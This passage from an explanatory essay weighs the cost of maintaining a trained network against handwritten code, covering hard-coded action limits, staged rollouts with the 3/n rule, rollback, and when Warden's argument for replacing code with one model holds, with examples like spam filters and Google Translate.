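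If the program acts on its answers, it needs limits as well. Suppose it moves pictures without cats into an archive on the phone. The team could make the program stop and raise an alarm after 500 moves in a day, which an ordinary user never reaches. This rule is a line of ordinary code, so it works whatever has gone wrong in the weights.

A new version should reach users in stages. It can first run silently beside the old one, as Tesla's networks did in customers' cars, so that the team can inspect the disagreements before anyone depends on the new answers. Then 1 percent of the phones get it, then perhaps 10 percent. The rarer the fault the team wants to catch, the longer it has to wait. By the 3/n rule, a fault that affects one picture in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 pictures. Someone still has to notice it, so the team compares complaints and corrections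 from phones with the new version against those from phones with the old one.

Rolling back a network is fairly easy. The old version is a file of numbers, and putting it back restores the old behaviour exactly, as long as the team also restores the code that prepares the pictures and the threshold for calling something a cat. Labels that users corrected or accepted under the bad version stay in the dataset, so the team has to record which version was running when it collected each label. A company that rents a language model from another firm can roll back only while that firm still offers the old version.

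### When one model is cheaper to maintain

All of this work is done in rounds, and a round takes about as long whether it addresses many faults or few. Suppose, for illustration, that a change to handwritten code takes two days, including tests, while collecting examples, retraining, testing and releasing a network takes 20. The two methods then take the same time at ten changes a round. A spam filter that meets 50 new tricks a month would need 100 days of programming or one 20-day round of training. For a billing program with one new rule a month, programming would take two days and training would still take 20. If a regression forces the team to repeat a round, the break-even number of changes rises.

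The spam filter's users also supply new labels whenever they mark a message as spam. Arpteg and colleagues describe a network for estimating property values that several Swedish banks had used for more than ten years. Similarly, every sale provides a new example with the right answer. Two data scientists and two other developers built the network. Its long use shows that a trained network can last, although the paper doesn't compare its upkeep with that of a handwritten system. The first version also depended on a large collection of old scripts for its data.

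Warden's argument therefore fits systems like Google Translate best. The old version already consisted of many entangled parts that learned from data, so Google lost little readable logic by replacing it. New translations keep appearing to train on, languages change slowly, and a slightly different wording seldom does harm. One network probably takes less work to maintain than the parts it replaced, even with the tests and monitoring it needs.

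The argument fails where people decide the rules and expect the program to follow them immediately, as with the airline's refund limit. A single network is also a poor choice when many other programs use its output, when other teams control its inputs, or when even one wrong answer on an old case has serious consequences. Each of these conditions adds tests to every round of training, whatever its purpose.

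Since Warden wrote, language models have made ordinary code easier to write and change. They can also label pictures and start training runs, but they can't supply the kinds of pictures missing from a dataset or shorten the week a team waits for the first phones to send back data.
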